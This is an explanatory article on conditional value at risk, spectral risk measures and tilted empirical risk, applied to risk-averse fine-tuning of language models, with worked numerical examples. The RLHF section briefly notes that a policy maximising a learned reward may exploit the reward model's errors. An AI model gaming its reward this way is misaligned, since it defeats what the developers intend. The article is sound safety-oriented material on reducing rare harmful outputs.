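# Training on the worst cases: conditional value at risk, tilted empirical risk and risk-averse fine-tuning

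## How a training objective combines many scores into one

A training objective combines a model's scores on many examples into the single number that a learning algorithm minimises or maximises. Most machine learning averages the scores. A smaller family of objectives gives extra weight to the worst scores. It includes conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, and tilted empirical risk, which uses an exponential to emphasise high losses. Both are familiar in finance. Researchers have more recently applied CVaR to fine-tuning language models, where the worry is rare harmful responses.

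### The mean and the distribution of losses

The loss on an example measures how badly the model did on it, so a high loss is bad. A cost, such as a score for harmfulness, runs the same way. A reward runs the other way, and the worst outcomes are those with the lowest reward. For n training examples with losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$, the mean objective is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i .$$

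Choosing the parameters that minimise the average training loss is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). "Risk" is the traditional statistical term for expected loss, and "empirical" means that the expectation is estimated from a sample. ERM is justified by the assumption that the training examples are independent draws from the same source as the cases the model will be used on later, which makes a low average in training evidence of a low average afterwards. Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures*, also note that the sample mean has good statistical behaviour and that many algorithms exist for objectives that are plain sums, but they still call averaging an "often unquestioned modeling choice".

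Suppose model P has a loss of 1 on each of ten examples, so its mean loss is 1. Model Q has a loss of 0 on eight of those examples, 2 on another and 6 on the last, so its mean loss is 0.8. Q is better by the mean, but whether it is the better choice depends on what a loss of 6 represents. Few people would object to Q if the losses are minutes of delay, but many would prefer P if the 6 is a chatbot telling a patient to take a dangerous dose.

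The mean doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the total. A third model with a loss of 0.8 on all ten examples has the same mean as Q, though it has no bad case. Telling the two apart requires the distribution of losses, which is how often each size of loss occurs. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, treat the mean as one of many properties of that distribution and argue that the choice of property deserves as much thought as the choice of loss function.

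The β-quantile is the smallest number u such that at least a fraction β of the losses are no larger than u. For Q, the 0.8-quantile is 0, the 0.9-quantile is 2 and the 1.0-quantile is 6. The tail is the bad end of the sorted list, and the tail fraction α is the share of outcomes it contains. At α = 0.1 the tail is the worst tenth, which for Q is the single loss of 6. At α = 0.2 it is the 6 and the 2. At α = 1 it includes every loss, so its average is the mean of all the losses. Holland and Tanabe index the tail by the quantile where it begins, so their β = 0.9 is α = 0.1 here. Papers on language models mostly use α as defined here.

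Language models provide real cases of Q. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. They first generated one output per request by greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest next token at every step. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe, each answering harmfully on 1.6% of requests. The researchers then drew 10,000 random outputs per request, and Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. The larger sample thus revealed a difference between the two models that greedy decoding had missed. These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, because all the requests were for harmful content. Rare outputs still matter at scale, since a failure with a probability of one in a million occurs about once a day on average in a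 model that receives a million queries a day.

### Weights on the sorted losses

Sort the losses from smallest to largest and write $\ell_{(i)}$ for the i-th in order. Mehta and colleagues study objectives of the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,\ell_{(i)}, \qquad 0 \le \sigma_1 \le \dots \le \sigma_n, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i = 1 .$$

Objectives whose weights add up to 1 and never fall as the losses get worse are called spectral risk measures. Equal weights of 1/n give the mean loss, and putting all the weight on the worst example gives the largest loss. Other weights give a value between the two. One intermediate rule, the second-order extremile, is the expected loss on the worse of two examples drawn at random with replacement. The weights for ten examples are as follows.

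| Rule | Weight on each loss of 0 | Weight on the 2 | Weight on the 6 | Result for Q | Result for P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Worse of two random draws | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1.48 | 1 |
| Average of the two largest | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 | 1 |
| Largest loss | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

P scores 1 under every rule because its losses are all equal. Q leads under the mean, but raising the weight on each of its two worst examples from 0.10 to 0.125 brings it level with P, and any higher weight puts P ahead. The preference for Q was therefore fragile, which the mean alone does not show.

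Tilted empirical risk also weights the losses, but its weights depend on the size of a loss as well as its rank, and they appear in the gradient (the direction in which training moves the parameters). *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) shows that the gradient is a weighted average of the examples' gradients, with weights proportional to exp(t × loss). At t = 0 the weights are uniform. At t = 0.5, the loss of 6 in Q gets about 65% of the weight, the 2 gets about 9%, and the eight zeros share the remaining 26%. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead minimises the worst average loss over a permitted set of reweighted versions of the data. The worst reweighting puts as much weight on the high losses as the set permits.

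The weights matter for training because they multiply the gradients. To differentiate a spectral risk, Mehta and colleagues sort the losses, take their weighted sum, and differentiate it with the order held fixed, which gives $\sum_i \sigma_i \nabla \ell_{(i)}$. Under the mean, the gradient of each of Q's ten examples has weight 1/10. Under the average of the two largest losses, the gradients of the examples with losses 6 and 2 each have weight 1/2. The other eight have weight zero, so that step does nothing to prevent their losses from rising until one of them enters the worst two. Concentrating the weight on fewer examples therefore uses less of the data at each step, and the examples that determine the update can change from one step to the next.

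### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

When a language model is fine-tuned, the scores are given to responses that the model itself generates. The model is a policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses y for each prompt x. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to raise the score from a reward model fitted to human comparisons. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline.

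Developers begin by fine-tuning a pretrained model on human demonstrations. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. From these comparisons the developers fit a reward model r(x, y), which assigns one number to a complete response. The fit uses the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is

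$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-[\,r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\,]\big)} .$$

A gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance of preferring the higher one, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Finally the developers adjust the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference policy, usually the model from the first step. (This β is a penalty strength and has nothing to do with the quantile level.) The KL divergence is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over responses drawn from the current policy. With β = 0.1, a response that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was under the reference incurs a charge of about 0.23. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect: as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a policy that maximises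 the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

Maximising this expression takes one trick. A sampled text does not vary smoothly with the policy's parameters θ, but its probability does. Because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of the expected score becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

with R standing for the reward after the KL charge. Sampling can estimate this. The algorithm draws responses, scores them, and moves θ so as to make each response more or less likely in proportion to its score. Subtracting a baseline, such as the policy's average score on the prompt, leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. What remains is the advantage. Suppose four responses to one prompt have rewards of 2, 2, 2 and −2. Their average is 1, so the advantages are 1, 1, 1 and −3. The update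 raises the probability of the three good responses and pushes down the bad one with three times the force. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a later variant in wide use, also divides by the standard deviation of the group, which gives 0.58 for each good response and −1.73 for the bad one.

Ordinary RLHF thus acts against the bad responses it samples, but its objective is still a mean over prompts and over the responses to each prompt. A response with a probability of one in a thousand carries a thousandth of the weight for its prompt, and a batch with a handful of samples per prompt will usually not contain it. Good responses can also offset bad ones in the mean. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection against methods that limit the expected harmfulness of outputs, and *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu,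 Joshi and colleagues, 2026) objects that expected harm is a single statistic that can miss rare catastrophic events. The two models from earlier illustrate the problem if their losses are treated as the harm scores of ten equally likely responses. Under a limit of 0.9 on expected harm, P fails and Q passes, even though one of Q's responses has a score of 6.

Chaudhary and colleagues replace the expected return with the average over the worst α fraction of returns. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) build on that work and argue that no single α is likely to suit every use. Medical advice may need a small α, while too much caution in casual conversation or creative writing reduces helpfulness and variety.

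### Whether heavier weights on the worst cases make a model safer

The arithmetic for P and Q shows which of two finished models a rule ranks higher. It is harder to determine whether giving the worst cases more weight in training produces safer behaviour than training on the average. For that to happen, the new objective must change the learned model, the cases with the worst scores must be the ones that cause the most real harm, and the improvement must hold on inputs the model has not seen.

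Changing the objective does not always change the model. If a network can drive the loss on every training example to zero, the same weights minimize both the mean loss and the largest loss. The form of the loss can also make two objectives equivalent. Holland and Tanabe, citing Zhai and colleagues, note that the CVaR objective reduces to the ordinary error rate when each loss records only pass or fail.

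Training acts on scores, and in RLHF the score is a proxy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) distinguishes the proxy reward, learned from preference data, from the "gold" reward that reflects what people want. A scoring error that barely changes the average can dominate the tail. If a judge model wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, and 10,000 outputs are sampled per request, that error alone would produce at least one wrongly flagged output for about 63% of requests. The Bradley–Terry fit uses only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the fit unchanged. A low reward therefore does not by itself show that one prompt went worse than another. In supervised learning, the problem is bad labels. Li and colleagues use a negative t, which gives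 high losses less weight, when they expect many of the largest losses to come from corrupted data.

The worst tenth of a thousand training examples is only a hundred, and a model can improve on those without improving on similar new inputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models fall into runaway generation, and also tested the open-weight ones for degenerate repetition. The estimated probabilities differed substantially between models and between prompt distributions. Their prompts are artificial, built from another language model's token embeddings, and they present the figures as controlled comparisons, not as rates to expect in use. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording of a request can considerably shift the probability of a harmful answer. A smaller tail on the training prompts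 is therefore weak evidence of safer behaviour until someone measures the tail on prompts not used in training.

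## Conditional value at risk

The average of Q's two largest losses, which put P ahead of Q in the earlier table, is an example of conditional value at risk. The name comes from value at risk (VaR), a measure that banks already used. For a random loss L and a tail fraction α,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)=\min\{u : \Pr(L\le u)\ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

VaR is therefore the (1 − α)-quantile of the loss. CVaR is the average loss within the worst α fraction of outcomes. Finance texts also call it expected shortfall, mean excess loss or tail VaR. They usually quote the confidence level 1 − α, commonly 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99.

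VaR marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure how large the losses in the tail are. At α = 0.2, Q has a VaR of 0 and P has a VaR of 1, so Q beats P by a wider margin on VaR than on the mean. Changing Q's loss of 6 to 600 would leave its VaR at 0 but raise its CVaR from 4 to 301.

VaR and CVaR can also differ widely for real portfolios. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, hedged a portfolio of shares and options in two Japanese companies by adjusting one holding at a time, with α = 0.05. After one of these hedges, the VaR was −205,927, which means a 95% chance of gaining at least 205,927 in a day. The CVaR, the average loss in the other 5% of cases, was 1,183,040. Two other hedges had the same VaR to the precision reported, −1,200,000, but CVaRs of 593,078 and 363,556. CVaR is never smaller than VaR, so a limit on CVaR also limits VaR, but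 not the reverse.

### When losses tie at the threshold

"The worst α fraction" needs a more careful definition when many outcomes share the threshold value, which happens constantly with pass/fail judges. Suppose a judge gives a loss of 1 to each harmful answer and 0 to every other answer, and 5% of answers are harmful. At α = 0.1, the VaR is 0. Averaging all losses at or above 0 includes every answer and gives 0.05. Averaging only the losses above 0 includes just the harmful answers and gives 1. Neither average covers exactly a tenth of the answers. The worst tenth consists of the harmful answers and an equal number of harmless ones, so the CVaR is 0.5.

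Writing v for the VaR, the general definition is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\Pr(L>v)\,\mathbb{E}[L\mid L>v]+\big(\alpha-\Pr(L>v)\big)\,v\Big].$$

The second term takes just enough of the tied outcomes to fill the tail. In probability theory an atom is a single value with positive probability, and the abstract of a talk, *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, describes CVaR as splitting the atom at the VaR. (If no loss lies strictly above v, the first term is zero and the CVaR is v.)

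In 1999, Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed that no single loss value has positive probability, and left the general case to a later paper. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* is that paper, and it covers the discrete distributions that come from scenarios and finite samples. Machine learning requires this version because each loss in a dataset of n examples has probability at least 1/n.

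The shortcut definition still appears in work on language models. Liu and colleagues define the CVaR of a reward as the mean of the outcomes no better than the VaR, which is correct only when there is no tie to split. The four responses from the first section have rewards of 2, 2, 2 and −2. At α = 0.5 the VaR is 2, so all four qualify and the shortcut gives their mean, 1. The worst half contains the −2 and one of the 2s, so the correct CVaR is 0. The error does not affect their training algorithm, which uses a different formula that handles ties correctly.

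### Finding the threshold by minimisation

CVaR looks awkward to optimise. Its definition depends on the VaR, and the VaR moves whenever the model changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev got around this by making the threshold a variable, η:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(z)_+$ is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The expectation is the average amount by which losses overshoot η.

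To see why this works, raise η by a tiny amount ε. The first term grows by ε. Every loss above η now overshoots by ε less, so the second term shrinks by ε × Pr(L > η)/α. The slope of the whole expression is therefore

$$1-\frac{\Pr(L>\eta)}{\alpha}.$$

The slope is negative while more than α of the probability lies above η, and positive once less than α does. The minimum falls where the sign changes, and the VaR is such a point. Substituting η = v gives

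$$v+\frac{1}{\alpha}\Pr(L>v)\big(\mathbb{E}[L\mid L>v]-v\big),$$

which rearranges into the general definition above. When exactly α of the probability lies above v, the two v terms cancel and leave the mean of the losses above v. When there is a tie at v, the slope jumps from negative to positive without passing through zero, but v is still a minimiser.

At α = 0.2 the factor 1/α is 5. The expression takes these values for the two models:

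| η | Average overshoot for Q | Value for Q | Average overshoot for P | Value for P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 0 | 3 |

For Q, η = 2 gives 2 + 5 × 0.4 = 4, the average of 2 and 6. Every η from 0 to 2 gives the same answer, because exactly a fifth of the losses lie above any threshold from 0 up to but not including 2. The VaR is the left end of this interval, as Rockafellar and Uryasev prove in general. For P, the minimum is 1, at η = 1. Both results match the earlier table.

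Training can minimise over the model's parameters θ and the threshold together:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta}\;\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(\theta)-\eta)_+\big].$$

Rockafellar and Uryasev show that solving this joint problem gives the same minimum as minimising the CVaR directly. With η fixed, an example whose loss is above η contributes its gradient multiplied by 1/α, and an example whose loss is below η contributes nothing. The joint objective is an expectation, so stochastic gradient methods apply, although estimating the tail from small batches introduces errors.

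If each loss is a convex function of θ, the joint objective is convex, so any local minimum is a global minimum. This holds for linear regression with squared error. The losses of neural networks are not convex in θ, so the objective is convex only in η. VaR doesn't have this guarantee even for simple models. Rockafellar and Uryasev cite earlier work in which the VaR calculated from scenarios had several local optima as a function of the portfolio.

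For a reward R, the signs change and the minimum becomes a maximum:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-R)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

For the four responses at α = 0.5, setting η = 2 gives 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, the correct value. Liu and colleagues fine-tune language models with this version. The right threshold η differs between prompts, so they train a second network alongside the policy to predict it from the prompt and the chosen α.

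### CVaR as the worst reweighting of the data

The same number has another description, which uses no threshold. Let outcome i have probability $p_i$ and loss $\ell_i$. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\max_{w}\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i,\qquad 0\le w_i\le\frac{p_i}{\alpha},\qquad \sum_i w_i=1 .$$

This is called the dual form. It gives CVaR as the largest average loss that reweighting the outcomes can produce, provided that no outcome gets more than 1/α times its original weight. To reach that maximum, put as much weight as the cap allows on the worst outcome, then on the next worst, until the weights add up to 1. Each of Q's outcomes has probability 0.1, so at α = 0.2 the cap is 0.5. The 6 and the 2 take half the weight each, which gives 4. At α = 0.15 the cap is two thirds. The 6 takes two thirds and the 2 takes the remaining third, which gives about 4.67. Only half of the 2's probability falls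 in the tail here, and the dual form handles that split without a special rule.

A short argument connects the two forms. For any permitted weights w and any threshold η,

$$\sum_i w_i\ell_i=\eta+\sum_i w_i(\ell_i-\eta)\;\le\;\eta+\sum_i w_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+\;\le\;\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i p_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+ .$$

The first inequality drops negative terms and the second uses the cap, so no reweighted average can exceed any value of the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise. With the strategy just described and η equal to the VaR, both inequalities become equalities, so the largest reweighted average equals the smallest value of the expression.

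Minimising CVaR is therefore a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) in which the cap limits the reweighting. Other caps, or penalties on how far the weights move from their original values, give other DRO objectives.

The CVaR is an upper bound on the average loss of every group that makes up at least α of the data, including groups nobody has identified. This is because putting all the weight on such a group, in proportion to its members' probabilities, multiplies each of those probabilities by at most 1/α, which the cap permits. If the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 3, then no group supplying 5% or more of the requests has an average loss above 3. The bound covers changes in how often the existing cases occur, but it doesn't cover kinds of requests that are missing from the data, since reweighting can't introduce them.

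The cap limits the influence of any single outcome. At α = 0.1, an answer with a probability of one in a thousand can receive at most one hundredth of the weight. This is ten times its weight in the mean but still small, which is an important limitation when failures are very rare. The cap also protects training from an absurd label. At the same α, one such label among a thousand examples gets at most 1% of the weight, whereas an objective based on the largest loss could give it all the weight.

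### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have, and they compared regulators' rules and quantile-based methods with them. In terms of losses, a risk measure ρ is coherent if it satisfies these conditions:

- Monotonicity: if $L_1\le L_2$ in every outcome, then $\rho(L_1)\le\rho(L_2)$.
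- Translation: adding a certain loss c raises the risk by c, so $\rho(L+c)=\rho(L)+c$.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(L_1+L_2)\le\rho(L_1)+\rho(L_2)$.

VaR fails subadditivity, the idea that combining two positions shouldn't create risk that was absent from both. Suppose two independent components each fail with probability 4%, at a cost of 1, and set α = 0.05. Each component costs nothing 96% of the time, so its VaR is 0. At least one fails with probability 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is more than 5%, so the VaR of the total cost is 1.

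| Measure at α = 0.05 | Each component alone | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CVaR | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.03 |

A firm that assessed the components separately by VaR would report no risk. Under CVaR, the worst 5% of cases for one component are the 4% in which it loses 1 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, for an average loss of 0.80. For the pair, the worst 5% are the 0.16% in which both fail and 4.84% in which only one does. The average loss is 1.03, which is less than 1.60, the sum of the two separate CVaRs.

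The dual form shows why CVaR always passes this test. In that form, CVaR is the largest average loss over all permitted reweightings. Under the weights that maximize the average total loss, that average is the sum of the two individual average losses. Neither can exceed the CVaR of the corresponding loss, so the CVaR of the total can't exceed the sum of the two CVaRs. The other three conditions hold for an average under any fixed weights, and taking the maximum preserves them.

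The same argument shows that the worst average over any fixed set of probability distributions is coherent. Artzner and colleagues also showed that every coherent measure is the worst average over some set of distributions. Choosing a coherent measure is therefore equivalent to choosing the set of reweightings for DRO.

VaR is subadditive when losses are jointly normal and α is below one half. In that case VaR and CVaR both equal the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which at α = 0.1 is about 1.28 for VaR and 1.76 for CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that if candidate portfolios have normal losses and the required expected return is a binding constraint, then minimising VaR, CVaR or variance selects the same portfolio. A tail objective can give a different result from variance when the standard deviation doesn't determine the shape of the tail. This was true of their Japanese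 portfolio, whose simulated losses fitted a normal curve poorly, and it is also true of a model that gives rare but very bad answers.

Coherence guarantees less for language models than for portfolios, because subadditivity concerns losses that add together, while fine-tuning a policy moves probability from one response to another. Suppose a model gives a response with loss 10 with probability p and one with loss 0 otherwise. At α = 0.5, the CVaR is 10 for every p from 0.5 to 1, so reducing p from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't change the objective, although the model has improved. Coherence doesn't prevent this flat region, but adding a KL penalty or some weight on the mean removes it.

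### Spectral risk measures

CVaR divides outcomes sharply, with equal weight inside the tail and none outside it. Spectral risk measures allow the weight to rise gradually. The first section gave them as weights on a sorted list, and for a general distribution the sum becomes an integral over quantiles:

$$\rho_\phi(L)=\int_0^1 \phi(u)\,F_L^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_L^{-1}(u)$ is the u-quantile of the loss. The function φ replaces the weights and follows the same rules. Chittepu and colleagues, who credit the class to Acerbi (2002), call φ the risk spectrum. For CVaR, φ is 0 up to u = 1 − α and 1/α beyond it. The worse of two random draws corresponds to φ(u) = 2u.

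VaR would have to put all its weight on one quantile and none on the worse quantiles above it. That weighting would break the rule that φ never decreases, so VaR is outside the class.

Every spectral risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail fractions. For ten equally likely losses, the CVaR at α = k/10 puts a weight of 1/k on each of the k worst. The mixture that reproduces the worse of two draws gives 2% to k = 1, 4% to k = 2, and so on up to 18% for k = 9, with the last 10% going to k = 10, which is the mean. For Q, this mixture equals 1.48, as in the earlier table. This averaging preserves the four conditions, so every spectral risk measure is coherent.

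Mixtures are also useful in training. Half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.2 gives a weight of 0.30 to each of Q's two bad examples and 0.05 to each of the other eight. The total is 2.4 for Q and 1 for P, so P is still preferred, and the eight good examples keep some influence on the gradient.

### The same CVaR with different worst outcomes

Suppose model R has a loss of 0 on 90 of 100 equally likely outcomes and 5 on the other ten. Model S also has a loss of 0 on 90 outcomes, but it has a loss of 1 on nine of the others and 41 on the last. Both models have a mean loss of 0.5. At α = 0.1, both have a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 5.

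| Measure | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 5 | 9 |
| CVaR, α = 0.02 | 5 | 21 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 5 | 41 |
| Worse of two random draws | 0.95 | 0.99 |

CVaR is an ordinary average inside the tail, so the objection to the mean also applies there. Moving from R to S improves nine answers by 4 each and worsens one by 36, which leaves the CVaR at α = 0.1 unchanged. In supervised training, the gradient of the loss of 41 gets the same weight, one tenth, as the gradient of a loss of 1. A spectral measure does not necessarily distinguish the models better. The expected loss of the worse of two draws barely differs between them, because its weights rise too gently toward the worst losses.

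Whether the even trade is a mistake depends on what the losses measure. If they count people harmed, it is at least defensible to treat one answer that harms 41 people and nine that harm one each as equal to ten that harm five each. But a learned cost model's scores may put answers in the right order even if an answer scored 41 is not 41 times as bad as one scored 1. Taking the square root of every loss keeps the order of the answers but changes the CVaR at α = 0.1 to 2.24 for R and 1.54 for S, so S looks safer. Squaring the losses also keeps the order but gives 25 for R and 169 for S, so R looks safer. VaR would rank the models the same way under all of these scales, but only because it ignores the sizes of the losses beyond the threshold.

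A limit on CVaR does restrict the worst outcome somewhat. If losses are never negative and the CVaR is C, an outcome with probability p no greater than α can have a loss of at most αC/p. For R and S, the bound on an outcome with probability 0.01 is 0.1 × 5/0.01 = 50, not far above the 41 in S. For an outcome with a probability of one in a million, the bound is 500,000, which would rule out very little. Developers can tighten the bound by limiting the CVaR at several tail fractions or by choosing a smaller α. At α = 0.01, the CVaR of S is 41, but the objective then depends only on the worst 1% of outcomes.

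## Tilted empirical risk and exponential utility

CVaR at α = 0.1 gives R and S the same score because it takes an ordinary average inside the tail. Tilted empirical risk has no tail fraction. It applies an exponential to every loss before averaging, so the single loss of 41 in S outweighs the nine answers on which S does better than R. For a non-zero number t, the tilt, it equals

$$\rho_t(L)=\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{t\ell_i}\Big).$$

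The logarithm and the division by t bring the result back to the units of the loss. If every example has the same loss, as in P, the tilted risk equals that loss for every t. At t = 0.1, the tilted risk is 0.63 for R and 4.72 for S, although both have a mean loss of 0.5.

Li and colleagues gave training on this objective the name tilted empirical risk minimisation (TERM). Replacing the sample average in the formula with an expectation over a whole distribution gives the quantity known in the financial risk literature as entropic risk.

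### The gradient and the limits

Differentiating the logarithm puts the sum of exponentials in the denominator, and the t from each exponent cancels the 1/t in front:

$$\nabla\rho_t=\frac{1}{t}\cdot\frac{\sum_i t\,e^{t\ell_i}\nabla\ell_i}{\sum_j e^{t\ell_j}}=\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{t\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\ell_j}} .$$

The ratio of two examples' weights depends only on t and the difference between their losses. At t = 1, an example whose loss is one unit higher than another's gets 2.72 times the weight, and one whose loss is six units higher gets 403 times the weight.

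| t | Tilted risk of Q | Weight on the 6 | Weight on the 2 | Weight on the eight zeros together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.21 | 0.03% | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| 0 (the mean) | 0.80 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 16.5% | 11.1% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 65.2% | 8.8% | 26.0% |
| 1 | 3.73 | 96.3% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 4.85 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

P scores 1 in every row. Q is still slightly better at t = 0.1, but P becomes better at about t = 0.103. By t = 1, training on Q would effectively mean training on one example.

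As t grows, the tilted risk approaches the largest loss. The sum of exponentials is at least $e^{t\ell_{\max}}$ and at most n times that, so

$$\ell_{\max}-\frac{\log n}{t}\;\le\;\rho_t(L)\;\le\;\ell_{\max}.$$

At t = 5, this already puts Q's tilted risk between 5.54 and 6. By the same argument, as t → −∞ the tilted risk approaches the smallest loss, which is 0 for Q.

For t near 0, expanding the exponential and then the logarithm gives

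$$\rho_t(L)=\text{mean}+\frac{t}{2}\,\text{variance}+\frac{t^2}{6}\,\text{third central moment}+\dots$$

A small positive tilt therefore adds a variance penalty to the mean. The variance of Q is 3.36, so at t = 0.1 the first two terms give 0.968. The exact value is 0.993, and the third term, 0.023, accounts for most of the difference. That term matters because a variance penalty alone penalizes unusually good outcomes as much as unusually bad ones. If the losses follow a normal distribution, the first two terms are exact. For Q at t = 1, they give 2.48, while the exact value is 3.73.

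Li and colleagues prove that as the tilt t rises from zero, the solution's largest training loss never increases and its average training loss never decreases. Their proof covers generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, but not neural networks, for which they rely on experiments.

### Tail probabilities and reweighting

The exponential average also limits how often large losses can occur. For t > 0, a loss is at least u exactly when $e^{tL}$ is at least $e^{tu}$. Markov's inequality, under which a non-negative quantity can reach a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c, then gives

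$$\Pr(L\ge u)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{tL}]}{e^{tu}}=e^{-t\,(u-\rho_t(L))}.$$

This is the Chernoff bound. Reducing the tilted risk reduces the bound at every threshold u, but how tight the bound is depends on t. For the probability of a loss of at least 6 in Q, t = 1 gives a bound of 10.4%, close to the true 10%, while t = 0.1 gives 61%. For a loss of at least 2, t = 1 gives a useless bound above 100%, and even the best positive t gives 86%, though the true probability is 20%.

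*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) sharpens the bound for losses that are never negative by subtracting 1 from both the numerator and the denominator, which also allows negative values of t. At t = −1, the bound for a loss of at least 2 in Q is 21.5%.

Setting the Chernoff bound equal to α and solving for u gives a threshold that losses reach with probability at most α:

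$$u=\rho_t(L)+\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{t}.$$

The smallest such threshold over all positive t is the entropic value at risk (EVaR), which Li and colleagues credit to Ahmadi-Javid (2012). For Q at α = 0.2, the EVaR is about 5.25, compared with a CVaR of 4.

Like CVaR, the tilted risk has a dual form. Where CVaR has a cap on each weight, the tilted risk has a charge for moving the weights q away from uniform:

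$$\rho_t(L)=\max_{q}\Big\{\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\frac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{uniform})\Big\},\qquad t>0 .$$

To check this, we can rearrange the definition of the gradient weights into $\ell_i=\rho_t+\tfrac{1}{t}\log(n w_i)$. After substitution, the expression in braces becomes $\rho_t-\tfrac{1}{t}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,w)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = w, so the maximum is ρ_t and the gradient weights attain it. Training on the tilted risk is thus a form of DRO with a KL penalty. Replacing the penalty with a hard limit, KL(q ‖ uniform) ≤ log(1/α), gives EVaR.

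The dual form also shows how the tilted risk can stand in for CVaR. Any weights that CVaR permits are at most 1/α times uniform, so their KL divergence from uniform is at most log(1/α). It follows that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)\;\le\;\rho_t(L)+\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{t}\qquad\text{for every } t>0 \text{ and every } \alpha .$$

Lowering the tilted risk at a single t therefore lowers an upper bound on CVaR at every tail fraction. The bound can be too loose to help. For Q at α = 0.2 and t = 0.1, the bound is 17.1, almost three times the largest loss.

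Tilted risk is an attractive substitute for CVaR because it is smooth. Its weights change gradually with the loss, whereas under CVaR an example's weight jumps from zero to its full value as its loss crosses the threshold. For positive t, the tilted objective is also convex if the losses are convex. Li and colleagues show that its curvature can grow in proportion to t, which forces gradient descent to take smaller steps. For the values of t they tested, tilted training needed at most twice as many iterations as ordinary training.

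### How the tilt differs from CVaR

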